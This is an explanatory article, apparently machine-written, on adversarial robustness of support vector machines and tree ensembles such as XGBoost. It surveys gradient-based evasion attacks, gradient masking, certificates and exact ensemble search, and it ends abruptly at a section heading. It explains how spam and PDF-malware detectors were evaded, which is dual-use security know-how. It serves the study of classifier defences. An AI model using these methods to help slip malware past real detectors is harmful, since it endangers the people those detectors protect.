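# Adversarial robustness of support vector machines and tree ensembles such as XGBoost

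## The models and how their robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a trained model misclassify it. The term comes from work on deep neural networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that the image network AlexNet classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. The altered photographs looked the same, but AlexNet labelled every one printed in the paper "ostrich".

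Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which many people had blamed on deep networks in particular. They tested both on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits with brightness from 0 to 1, and let every pixel change by up to 0.25. A linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered test images wrong, and a deep "maxout" network got 89.4% wrong. The 2013 experiments had already suggested that the problem was shared, since a lightly regularised linear classifier failed on every training image after an average change of 0.062 per pixel, and two small neural networks did so after 0.058 and 0.065.

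Adversarial attacks were also studied before they became well known. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters by changing a few words. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, a 2026 paper, still credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing adversarial examples. The robustness of older methods matters in practice because companies use boosted trees and other older methods to detect fraud and malware.

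### The models

A toy mail filter can illustrate the main families. Its two features are how many times the words "prize" and "meeting" appear in an email. It has two training emails, a spam message with counts (3, 1) and a legitimate one with counts (1, 3).

A linear support vector machine (SVM) computes a weighted sum of the features, g(x) = w·x + b, and labels the email spam if this score is positive. Many straight lines separate the two training emails. SVM training picks the line farthest from the nearest training points, and that distance is the margin. Here the line runs where the two counts are equal, the score is (prize − meeting)/2, and the margin is √2, or about 1.41. Real classes usually overlap, so most SVMs have a "soft" margin, which means that training allows some points on the wrong side but penalizes them.

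A kernel SVM scores an email by its similarity to the training emails: g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b, where yᵢ is +1 if training email i is spam and −1 if it is legitimate, αᵢ is a learned weight and k measures similarity. The usual choice is the Gaussian (RBF) kernel, k = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²). A large γ means a short length scale, so only nearby training emails affect the score much. With γ = 0.5, weights of 1 and b = 0, an email with counts (2, 1) has similarity 0.607 to the spam message and 0.082 to the legitimate one, so it scores about 0.52 and is labelled spam. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, use "kernel machine" for any model with a score of this form, including models trained with other losses.

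A decision tree is a chain of threshold tests. For example, a tree for the filter could classify a message as legitimate if "prize" occurs fewer than two times. Otherwise, it would classify the message as spam if "meeting" occurs fewer than two times, and as legitimate if not. The training algorithm builds the tree from the top down, choosing at each step the feature and threshold that best separate the classes.

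A random forest consists of many trees, each grown on a random resample of the training data and limited to a random subset of the features at each split. The forest averages the trees' outputs or takes a majority vote. In a vote among three trees, an email is labeled spam if at least two of them classify it as spam.

Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, and each new tree fits the error left by the sum of the earlier trees. Suppose the target for a spam message is 1 and the first tree outputs 0.6. The second tree trains on the remaining 0.4. If it outputs 0.3, the sum is 0.9 and the third tree trains on the remaining 0.1.

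XGBoost is a popular software system for gradient boosting. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that 17 of the 29 winning solutions published in 2015 on the blog of Kaggle, the data-science contest site, used XGBoost. One of its refinements is a penalty for each extra leaf. If a split would lower the training loss by 0.2 and the penalty is 0.5, XGBoost does not make the split. Such details matter little to an attacker. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) treats both boosted trees and random forests as a sum of tree outputs compared with a threshold, so the same attack works on both.

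A neural network passes its input through layers, each a set of weighted sums followed by a simple nonlinear function. A network with a single hidden unit could compute h = max(0, prize − meeting) and then the score 2h − 1. The spam message gives h = 2 and a score of 3, and the legitimate one gives h = 0 and a score of −1. Training adjusts the weights using backpropagation, which applies the chain rule to calculate how the error depends on each weight.

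### Which models have usable gradients

An attacker can use the gradient of the score with respect to the input to find the small change that moves the score fastest. For a linear SVM, the gradient is the weight vector w. For a Gaussian-kernel SVM, it is the sum of the terms −2γαᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ), and for a neural network it is computed with the chain rule. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, originally from 2013) gives all three gradients. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) nevertheless lists SVMs beside decision trees as non-differentiable. A gradient attack uses the score, which changes smoothly for an SVM with a smooth kernel, even though the label jumps at the decision boundary as it does for any classifier.

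A tree ensemble's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, and then it jumps, so its gradient with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere. The "gradient" in gradient boosting is that of the training loss with respect to the model's output, which doesn't help an attacker choose a change to the input.

A model's gradient can be uninformative at some points. The toy network's gradient is zero at the legitimate email (1, 3), because max(0, z) is flat around z = −2. The gradient of a Gaussian-kernel score is likewise almost zero far from all training points. A gradient-based attack that starts in such a region may stall even though there is an adversarial example nearby. The model then appears more robust than it is, which researchers call gradient masking.

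### The size of a change

Suppose an input has three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attacker changes (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.7). The differences are 0.1, 0 and −0.2. Four norms measure them:

- ℓ0 counts the features changed: 2.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes: 0.3.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, √(0.01 + 0.04), or about 0.22.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change: 0.2.

Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, name ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ as the usual norms for images. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in the stated norm. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. Moving all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that when features are yes-or-no, any successful attack has an ℓ∞ size of exactly 1, so ℓ∞ cannot be used to distinguish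 a robust model from a weak one.

The harm a change does depends on its direction as well as its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel to MNIST test images, and one of their networks got 2.6% of them wrong, hardly more than without noise. Adversarial changes of the same average size raised its error to 100%. When the noise was ten times as strong, which left the digits barely readable, about half the images were still classified correctly. Random changes to hundreds of pixels mostly cancel out in their effect on the score, whereas an attacker can choose changes that all move it the same way.

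The difference between random and worst-case perturbations also matters for defences. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on images with random noise of ±0.25 per pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images. Adversarial training, in which they continually generated worst-case images and trained on those as well, reduced the error to 17.9%.

### What the attacker may touch and know

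An evasion attack changes a model's inputs after training, as when a spammer adds the word "meeting" to a message to get it past a filter. Poisoning is tampering with the training data. A spammer might do this by sending in mislabelled messages in the hope that the provider will train the next filter on them. Robustness to one kind of attack does not imply robustness to the other, and the experiments on SVMs and trees that follow concern evasion.

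In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, such as its weights, support vectors or tree thresholds. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe scores or labels. Biggio and Roli add that every attacker knows something about the model, since anyone who attacks an image classifier knows at least that the features are pixels. An attacker without access to the model can also train a substitute on similar data, attack that, and rely on transfer, the tendency of one model's adversarial examples to fool another.

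### Four measures

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change of size at most ε. Formally, an input x with true label y counts only if the model labels x + δ as y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. At ε = 0, this is ordinary accuracy.

The minimal perturbation is the size of the smallest change to a given input that causes an error. Computing it exactly often takes too much computation, so many experiments report the average distance to a successful attack, which is the average size of the smallest changes that a practical method found. Szegedy and colleagues expressed theirs as a root-mean-square change per pixel. For a single MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, the ℓ2 norm is this figure multiplied by 28, the square root of 784, so 0.058 corresponds to about 1.6.

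*Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) defines a classifier as robust on an input if no allowed change to the input alters the label the classifier gives it. A certificate is a proof that the classifier is robust on a particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which a certificate exists.

Five invented test inputs show how the measures relate.

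| Test input | True minimal perturbation | Smallest change an attack finds | Distance a certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong from the start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Average of B to E | 0.0875 | 0.125 | 0.0575 |
| Accuracy at ε = 0.06 | 40% | 60% | 20% |

The attack misses the adversarial example for input C at 0.05, so it overestimates robust accuracy. It can never underestimate it, because every success is an actual misclassification within the budget. Certificates can underestimate robust accuracy. The one for input D proves safety only up to 0.04, although the model is safe almost up to 0.08. They never overestimate it, because a valid proof cannot cover a distance at which an adversarial example exists. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between the two estimates, and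 an exact method can compute it.

Both errors can be large. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, a Gaussian-kernel SVM, and their most aggressive strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files. Biggio and Roli explain that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one. Šrndić and Laskov later used a gradient attack and found that such detectors were vulnerable. The example for proofs comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who bounded how much each of AlexNet's eight weighted layers can magnify a change. The product of the eight bounds is roughly 790,000. They stress that small bounds would have ruled out adversarial examples, but large ones do not show that any exist.

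The average minimal perturbation and robust accuracy can also rank models differently. For example, a second model might also get A wrong but have a minimal perturbation of 0.07 on each of B to E. Its average is lower than the first model's 0.0875, but its robust accuracy at ε = 0.06 is 80%, twice the first model's. At ε = 0.10, however, the second model's robust accuracy is 0% and the first model's is 20%. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting accuracy against an increasing perturbation budget.

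### What a fair comparison needs

To compare the robustness of an SVM or a tree ensemble with that of a neural network, an experimenter has to use the same norm, ε and feature scale for both. For example, if a feature runs from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 10, an ε of 0.1 allows a change of 10 units when the feature is rescaled to the range 0 to 1, but only 1 unit when it is measured in standard deviations.

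Attack strength is harder to equalise. Attacking the trees with an exact search and the network with a quick gradient method would bias the comparison in the network's favour, because the gradient method might miss the network's weak points. Using the lowest accuracy from several attacks reduces this problem but does not remove it. Yadav and colleagues do this with two white-box attacks and also run a black-box attack to check for gradient masking.

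Comparisons of robustness should also include ordinary accuracy. The most robust classifier in the 2013 MNIST table was a linear one with extreme regularisation, which failed completely only at an average change of 0.14 per pixel. But it misclassified 20% of the unaltered test digits, compared with 1.64% for a network that failed at 0.058.

### Two early expectations

Papernot and colleagues suggested that SVMs might be robust because training maximises their margin, and that decision trees might be robust because they are non-differentiable.

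*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) lists robustness to input perturbations among the benefits of large-margin classifiers. If an input lies at distance γ from the decision boundary, no perturbation smaller than γ can change its predicted label. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that, when the training classes overlap, standard regularised SVM training is equivalent to minimising the error under a worst-case disturbance of the training points. However, their theorem limits the total disturbance across all training points, whereas an evasion attacker can perturb every test input by the full ε.

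The margin is also the distance from the boundary to the nearest training points, and a new input may lie closer. For a kernel SVM, this distance is measured in the kernel's feature space, where a small change to the input can be a large move. With a Gaussian kernel, two inputs at distance r are √(2 − 2exp(−γr²)) apart in that space. If γ = 100 and r = 0.1, they are 1.12 apart, and the greatest possible distance is 1.41.

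Two papers argue that ordinary SVM training can make a model less robust. According to *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019), maximising the smallest margin tends to reduce the average margin, which leaves typical inputs easier to attack. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) constructs a data set with one feature that usually matches the label and many weak features whose averages are each shifted slightly, by η, towards the correct class. A soft-margin SVM learns to rely on the weak features and is at least 99% accurate. An attacker who can shift each feature by 2η moves these averages towards the wrong class, and accuracy falls to 1% or less. This proves that a margin does not always protect an SVM, but the proof uses artificial data and does not establish how often a margin helps on real data.

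The case for expecting trees to be robust is weaker, because it depends more on the attacker's tools than on the model. Standard attacks on neural networks need a gradient, which trees lack, but this does not change the distance from an input to the nearest threshold that would alter the prediction. Chen and colleagues give an example of ten points that a single split classifies with 80% accuracy. All ten lie so close to the threshold that small ℓ∞ changes can reduce the accuracy to zero. Attackers can also search for adversarial inputs without a gradient. For a single tree, Papernot and colleagues look for a nearby leaf with a different label and change the features on the path to it. For whole ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues formulate the search for the minimal perturbation as an optimisation problem that a standard solver can solve exactly, although this can take impractically long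 in the worst case.

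## Gradient attacks on SVMs: handwritten digits and PDF malware, 2013

A linear SVM is the simplest of these models to attack, because the minimal perturbation of any input has an exact formula. The score is g(x) = w·x + b, so a change δ moves it by w·δ, and the attacker reaches the decision boundary when w·δ = −g(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, so no change with ℓ2 length below |g(x)|/‖w‖₂ can reach the boundary. The change δ = −g(x)w/‖w‖₂², which runs along the weight vector, reaches it with exactly this length.

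In ℓ∞, the attacker can move every feature by up to ε and does best by moving each one the full distance against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the distance to the boundary is |g(x)|/‖w‖₁. In ℓ1, the attacker does best by changing only the feature whose weight has the largest absolute value, and the distance is |g(x)| divided by that value.

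Suppose a linear SVM classifies 784-pixel images, all its weights are +0.05 or −0.05, and one input has a score of 2. The absolute weights add up to 39.2, so the input's ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is 2/39.2, or 0.051, which is about 13 of 255 grey levels. The ℓ2 norm of the weights is 0.05 × 28 = 1.4, so the ℓ2 distance is 1.43. If every pixel instead moves by 0.051 with a random sign, each shifts the score by about 0.0026, and the sum of these shifts has a standard deviation of 0.07. The attacker's change moves the score by 2, which is 28 times that standard deviation.

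The example leaves out the limits of the pixel scale. A black pixel cannot get darker. If half of the pixels cannot move in the direction the attacker wants, the other half have to move by 0.102.

The factor of 28 is the square root of the number of pixels. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that a similar gap exists for every linear classifier. They compared the minimal perturbation with the largest radius at which random changes flip the label no more than a set fraction of the time. The ratio of that radius to the minimal perturbation grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of features. With 784 features and a 1% limit, their theorem puts the ratio between about 9 and 30.

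They also found an upper limit on the robustness of linear classifiers, whatever the training method. If the two classes are equally common, the boundary passes through the origin, and the classifier makes no errors, the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the boundary is at most half the distance between the class means. Any accurate linear classifier is therefore fragile when the class means are nearly equal.

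Their illustration uses four-pixel images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, with the vertical ones slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier and one that multiplies pairs of pixels both classify these images with 100% accuracy. The linear classifier can separate the classes only by total brightness, so if the brightness offset is 0.05 per pixel, an ℓ2 change of 0.1 is enough to flip its output. The other classifier can detect the line's direction, and flipping its output takes a change of 0.71.

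Fawzi and colleagues then trained SVMs to tell the digit 4 from the digit 5, using 2,000 MNIST images scaled to unit length. On average, a training image was 0.72 away from the nearest image of the other digit. The changes that fooled the linear SVM were about a tenth of that size and hardly visible.

### Searching with the gradient

A kernel SVM can have a curved boundary, for which there is generally no such formula, so the attacker has to search. The method that Biggio and colleagues published in 2013 works on any classifier whose score is differentiable. Starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker solves

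minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where a positive score means "malicious", d is a distance suited to the application and d_max is the perturbation budget. This is a different aim from finding the minimal perturbation. An input that only just crosses the boundary would fail if the defender adjusted the threshold slightly, so the attacker uses the budget to get as far across as possible.

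When the attack uses gradient descent against an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, each malicious training example pushes the input away and each legitimate one pulls it closer. The strength of each push or pull depends on the example's learned weight, its similarity to the input and its distance from the input.

In the toy mail filter with γ = 0.5, the email with counts (2, 1) scores 0.52. The gradient of the score there is (0.69, −0.16), so the fastest way to lower the score is to reduce "prize" and slightly increase "meeting". A step of length 0.5 leads to (1.51, 1.12), where the score is 0.18. A second step of the same length leads to (1.08, 1.36), where the score is −0.11 and the filter labels the email legitimate.

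Real attacks have constraints that this example leaves out. If a step leaves the permitted region, the algorithm projects the point back onto the region's edge. Word counts must be whole numbers, so for discrete features the attack picks the permitted change that best matches the gradient while lowering the objective. A spammer who can only add words could raise "meeting" from 1 to 3, which lowers the toy score from 0.52 to −0.52. The search ends when another step barely lowers the objective.

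Besides stalling where the score is flat, gradient descent can head away from the boundary, because training constrains the score only where there are training examples. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a density term:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over n examples that the classifier labels legitimate, k falls off with distance, h sets how quickly it does so, and λ sets how much the term counts. The term rewards inputs that resemble many legitimate ones. It gives the search a direction even where g is flat, but the path is less direct and may use up more of the budget. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, add that it can steer the search past successful attacks in sparsely populated regions, especially when the budget is tight.

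The 2013 experiments used two kinds of attacker. The perfect-knowledge attacker knew the features and the trained classifier. The limited-knowledge attacker knew only the features and the type of classifier, so it trained a substitute on a separate sample labelled by the target classifier and attacked the substitute.

### Digits and PDF files

For the digit experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 100 MNIST images of the digits 3 and 7, then altered one correctly classified 3 as a demonstration. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels (19.6 in ℓ1 on the 0-to-1 scale), equivalent to turning about 20 black pixels white. The attack reached this limit in 500 steps of 10 grey levels.

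Without the density term, the score fell quickly and the SVM classified the image as a 7, though it only weakly resembled one. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. The perfect-knowledge attacker did not need the density term here because the gradient of a linear SVM is the same everywhere, so following it always lowers the score.

The second experiment measured error rates in detecting PDF malware. Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious PDF files from a public collection and 500 benign ones from the web, and randomly split them five times into 500 files for training and 500 for testing. They represented each file by its counts of about 100 structural keywords, with each count capped at 100. Because removing content might break a file, the attacker could only raise counts, by up to 50 in total (ℓ1 distance).

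They set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of benign files, and plotted the share of malicious files it missed against the attacker's budget. Each test set held only about 250 benign files, so the threshold depended on one or two of them.

| Target | Attack on the score alone, perfect knowledge | Effect of adding the density term (λ = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 5 to 10 added keywords evaded it almost every time | Less evasion for the same budget |
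| Gaussian-kernel SVM | Harder to evade than the linear SVM | Significantly more evasion with γ = 1 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | Seemed much more robust than either SVM | Much more evasion |

Regularisation strength did not change the linear SVM's result. The attack follows the ℓ1 formula, raising the count whose weight most helps the attacker until it reaches the cap, then moving on to the next.

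The neural network's apparent robustness is an early example of gradient masking. Its output passes through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), which is nearly flat when h is large. Lowering h from 10 to 9, for example, lowers the output only from 0.99995 to 0.99988. For most malicious files, the attack on the score alone stopped after a few steps. Adding the density term gave the attack a usable gradient, and evasion rose for both kinds of attacker. Minimizing h directly would also have avoided the flat output, since h and the output rank all inputs in the same order, although the sigmoids in the hidden units could still have flattened the gradient. The first column of results therefore does not show that neural networks were safer than SVMs.

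Limiting the attacker's knowledge protected the classifiers very little. The attacker trained the substitute on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target had. Without the density term, this attacker evaded the targets only slightly less often than the attacker with perfect knowledge. Against the Gaussian-kernel SVM, the 2014 account reports no significant gain from the density term for this weaker attacker.

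Biggio and colleagues suggested training classifiers to enclose the legitimate class tightly, so that an attacker would have to imitate legitimate samples closely. This would make evasion harder when the malicious content has to stay in the file, but they expected it to cause more false alarms.

### What regularisation guarantees

The PDF results may seem hard to reconcile with the theorem of Xu and colleagues on regularised SVM training, but its details explain why there is no contradiction. The adversary in the theorem moves the training points xᵢ by amounts δᵢ, subject to the shared limit Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c. When the classes overlap, minimising the worst-case loss against this adversary is the same problem as minimising

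c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

which is a standard regularised SVM.

The proof relies on the fact that moving a point by δᵢ raises its loss by at most ‖w‖‖δᵢ‖, so the adversary can add at most c‖w‖ in total. Since the classes overlap, the SVM misclassifies at least one training point, and the adversary can reach this bound by using the whole limit on that point.

Penalising the ℓ2 norm of the weights corresponds to ℓ2 disturbances, and penalising their ℓ1 norm corresponds to ℓ∞ disturbances, the same pairs as in the distance formulas. A defender who expects small changes to every pixel therefore has a reason to penalise ‖w‖₁.

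With 1,000 training points and c = 5, the adversary in the theorem can move each point by only 0.005 on average, whereas an evasion attacker might move every test input by 0.1. Allowing 0.1 for every training point would require c = 100. Xu and colleagues consider a penalty that large too conservative, because it assumes the worst case for every point at once.

A nonlinear kernel weakens the guarantee further. The corresponding theorem covers disturbances in the kernel's feature space, where an SVM is a linear classifier. With a Gaussian kernel, the training data are always separable in that space, so the regularised loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and minimising one is no longer exactly equivalent to minimising the other.

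Some protection carries over to the inputs. Xu and colleagues show that for smooth kernels, including the Gaussian, a small change to the input causes only a small change in feature space. With the Gaussian kernel, an ℓ2 change of size r can move the score by at most ‖w‖√(2 − 2exp(−γr²)), where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector in feature space. The label cannot change if the score is further from zero than this.

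In the toy filter, ‖w‖ is 1.40 and the email (2, 1) scores 0.52, so by the bound, no ℓ2 change smaller than 0.38 can flip the label. The true distance to the boundary is 0.71. The guarantee is useful here, but it weakens as ‖w‖ grows. Suppose an SVM with the same γ has 1,000 support vectors, each with a weight of 1 and almost no similarity to the others. Then ‖w‖ is about 32, and an input with a score of 1 has a guaranteed distance of only about 0.03. Regularisation keeps ‖w‖ down but does not ensure that the guaranteed distance is large enough to matter in a given application.

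Xu and colleagues also describe an extreme case, a kernel equal to 1 when two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. An SVM with this kernel can fit its training data perfectly, yet it gives every new input the same label, because the kernel is 0 between a new input and every training example. A Gaussian kernel approaches this kernel as γ grows.

### Kernel width and failed attacks

In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) measured how γ affects gradient attacks. They trained Gaussian-kernel SVMs on pairs of digits from MNIST and from USPS (digits scanned from envelopes), and on Spambase (4,601 emails). An attack counted as successful if the SVM misclassified the altered input within 30 steps. The results for the MNIST digits 1 and 2 were as follows.

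| γ | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Attacks that turned a 1 into a 2 | Attacks that turned a 2 into a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.4% | 100% | 94.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 100% | 17.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 90.1% | 11.3% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 36.3% | 15.2% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The attacks' success rate fell sharply over a narrow range of γ, while accuracy hardly changed. It dropped similarly for the other digit pairs, but at different values of γ. On Spambase it fell more gradually, with attacks on legitimate emails succeeding 61.7% of the time at γ = 0.2 and 9.9% at γ = 100. Linear SVMs on the MNIST pairs failed under every attack.

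When Han and Rubinstein limited changes to MNIST images to 39.2 in ℓ1 and 0.3 in ℓ∞, the success rate for turning a 3 into a 4 fell from 100% to 34.5% for γ = 0.01, but only from 14.8% to 12.5% for the narrower kernel, γ = 0.125. The gap between the two kernels shrank from 85 percentage points to 22, so much of the narrower kernel's apparent advantage on this pair came from attacks that made large changes.

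A narrow kernel can make a gradient-descent attack fail without moving the boundary. Suppose an SVM has one positive training example at (0, 0) and one negative example at (10, 0), with equal weights and b = 0. For any γ, the boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, so the minimal perturbation for an input at (0, 1) is 5 units. With γ = 0.01, gradient descent starts mostly to the right, towards the boundary. With γ = 1, the negative example is too far away to noticeably affect the gradient, so the attack moves straight up, away from the positive example. The score falls from 0.37 towards zero but never becomes negative, so the attack fails.

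Han and Rubinstein identified this failure themselves. Altered inputs became less like their original class without becoming more like the other one, and got stuck between the two. They proposed predicting this, without running an attack, from the share of support vectors that have a support vector of the opposite class within a distance of 2/√γ. At that distance the kernel similarity is e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. For attacks that turned a 1 into a 2, the share was 100% at γ = 0.05, 35% at γ = 0.125 and 0.1% at γ = 0.5. A low share indicates that the other class has little influence on the gradient. The share therefore helps predict whether gradient descent will work, but it does not measure the distance to the boundary.

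A better test is to attack the same model in a different way. Han and Rubinstein devised the gradient-quotient attack for SVMs that distinguish all ten digits. Such a model computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Their standard attack lowers the top score, f₁, whereas the new one lowers the ratio f₁/f₂, where f₂ is the second-highest score. If both scores are positive, the ratio's gradient combines a push to lower f₁ with a push to raise f₂, and the second push gets f₁/f₂ times the weight of the first. With scores of 0.8 and 0.02, that factor is 40, so even a small gradient from the second class can affect the attack's direction.

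On MNIST with γ = 0.5, gradient descent fooled two SVMs on 24.4% and 23.7% of inputs. The quotient attack fooled those two SVMs and three others on 100% of inputs. It also succeeded every time at the other values of γ that Han and Rubinstein tried, from 0.01 to 10. Gradient descent's low success rates on this task were therefore due to the weakness of the attack rather than the robustness of the SVMs.

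Successful attacks on the Gaussian-kernel SVMs needed an average ℓ1 change of about 17.8, slightly less than the 19.3 to 20.9 needed for linear SVMs under the same attack. The Gaussian-kernel models were more accurate, at about 95% against 89%, but there is no evidence in these figures that they were harder to fool.

The quotient attack can also fail when f₂ is negative, because lowering the ratio then pushes both scores up and can leave the original class on top. This happened on USPS, where success rose only from 38.2% to 71.2%. In a two-class SVM, the second score is the negative of the first, so the ratio is always −1 and its gradient is zero. The attack therefore cannot test whether the 1.5% success rate in the two-digit experiment reflects real robustness.

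Su and Li (2022), in *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines*, attacked two-class SVMs differently. They looked for the smallest ℓ2 change r that takes the score just past the boundary. At such a point, r must be parallel to the gradient of the score at the altered input, x + r. This condition and the requirement on the score form a system of equations, which they gave to a standard numerical solver. The solver also uses gradients, but the equations involve the gradient at x + r, so a misleading gradient at the original input x need not stop the attack.

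With suitable settings, their method fooled Gaussian-kernel SVMs on all 366 images of the digits 0 and 1 and all 4,038 images of dogs and trucks from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In a separate test on one image of a 1 and one of an 8, it found solutions for six values of γ from 0.00001 to 0.09.

A 100% success rate is limited evidence of a strong attack here, because Su and Li prove that a successful change always exists. The attacker can replace the input with a correctly classified training example of the other class. Solving their equations also does not guarantee the smallest change. The size of the change, r, matters more, but they judge it mainly from pictures, in which the altered images look much like the originals. Their range of γ also does not reach 0.5, where gradient descent did worst at turning a 1 into a 2.

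Other experiments do suggest that a narrower kernel or a Gaussian one can help. On the digits 4 and 5, Fawzi and colleagues found that a Gaussian-kernel SVM took larger changes to fool with a short length scale than with a long one. A 2016 comparison of seven models also found a Gaussian-kernel SVM the hardest to evade. But Fawzi and colleagues estimated the size of the change needed with a gradient-based search, which they note can only overestimate it, and such a search is likely to miss smaller changes when the kernel is narrow. The black-box check in the 2026 kernel experiments addresses this risk.

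*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) proves robustness guarantees for Gaussian-kernel classifiers by bounding how fast the difference between two class scores can change anywhere within an ℓ2 ball around the input. If the predicted class leads by 1 and the lead can shrink by at most 4 per unit of distance inside the ball, no change smaller than 0.25 can alter the prediction, provided the ball's radius is at least 0.25. A flat spot at the input cannot produce a false guarantee, because the bound covers every point in the ball.

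## Seven models compared on the digits 2 and 6, 2016

Gradient attacks cannot measure how robust a tree ensemble is, because its score is flat between thresholds. Kantchelian and colleagues developed an exact search for the smallest change to an input that flips an ensemble's predicted label. In a 2016 conference paper, they used it in an early direct comparison of boosted trees and a random forest with an SVM, a neural network and linear models.

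The task was to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They took 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images from MNIST and trained seven models.

| Model | Settings | Test error | Search for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ℓ1 penalty | Linear | 1.5% | Exact |
| Logistic regression, ℓ2 penalty | Linear | 1.5% | Exact |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 1,000 trees of depth 4 | 0.25% | Exact |
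| Random forest | 80 trees of depth up to 22 | 0.20% | Exact |
| Piecewise-linear model | 30 linear functions per digit | 0.20% | Exact |
| Neural network | Hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 units | 0.25% | Best effort |
| Gaussian-kernel SVM | γ = 0.04 | 0.25% | Best effort |

Logistic regression converts a linear score into a probability, so its decision boundary is flat, like that of a linear SVM. The piecewise-linear model computes 30 linear scores for each digit and picks the digit with the highest score overall.

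Five of the models each misclassified four or five test images (0.20% or 0.25%), so they were practically equal in accuracy. The two linear models each misclassified about 30. Kantchelian and colleagues tuned every model on the test images to get the best version of each kind, which makes the error rates slightly too low.

They then picked 100 test images that every model classified correctly. For each image and each model, they looked for the smallest change that would flip the predicted label, measured in ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

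### Why the search is hard

An attacker can easily find the smallest change that flips a single tree's label. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of inputs, so the attacker can compute the distance to every box with the other label and take the nearest. In an ensemble, the attacker has to pick one leaf from every tree, and the boxes of those leaves must all overlap for any input to reach them. A thousand trees with 16 leaves each allow 16¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, although most are impossible.

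Kantchelian and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a tree ensemble gives any input a positive score, even with no limit on how far that input is from the original. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a fast method for solving every case. Such a method would also lead to fast solutions for every other problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

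The proof turns 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT puzzle has variables that are true or false and a list of clauses, such as "x₀ is true, or x₁ is false, or x₂ is true". Solving it means deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause. In the ensemble, a feature above 0.5 stands for "true", and each clause becomes one small tree. If there are 13 clauses, each tree outputs −13 when its clause is false and +1 otherwise. The outputs add up to 13 when every clause is satisfied, but to at most −13 + 12 = −1 when any clause is false. A fast way to find inputs with positive scores would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

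This result concerns the worst case. Ensembles trained on real data may be much easier to search than ensembles built from hard puzzles.

### An exact search

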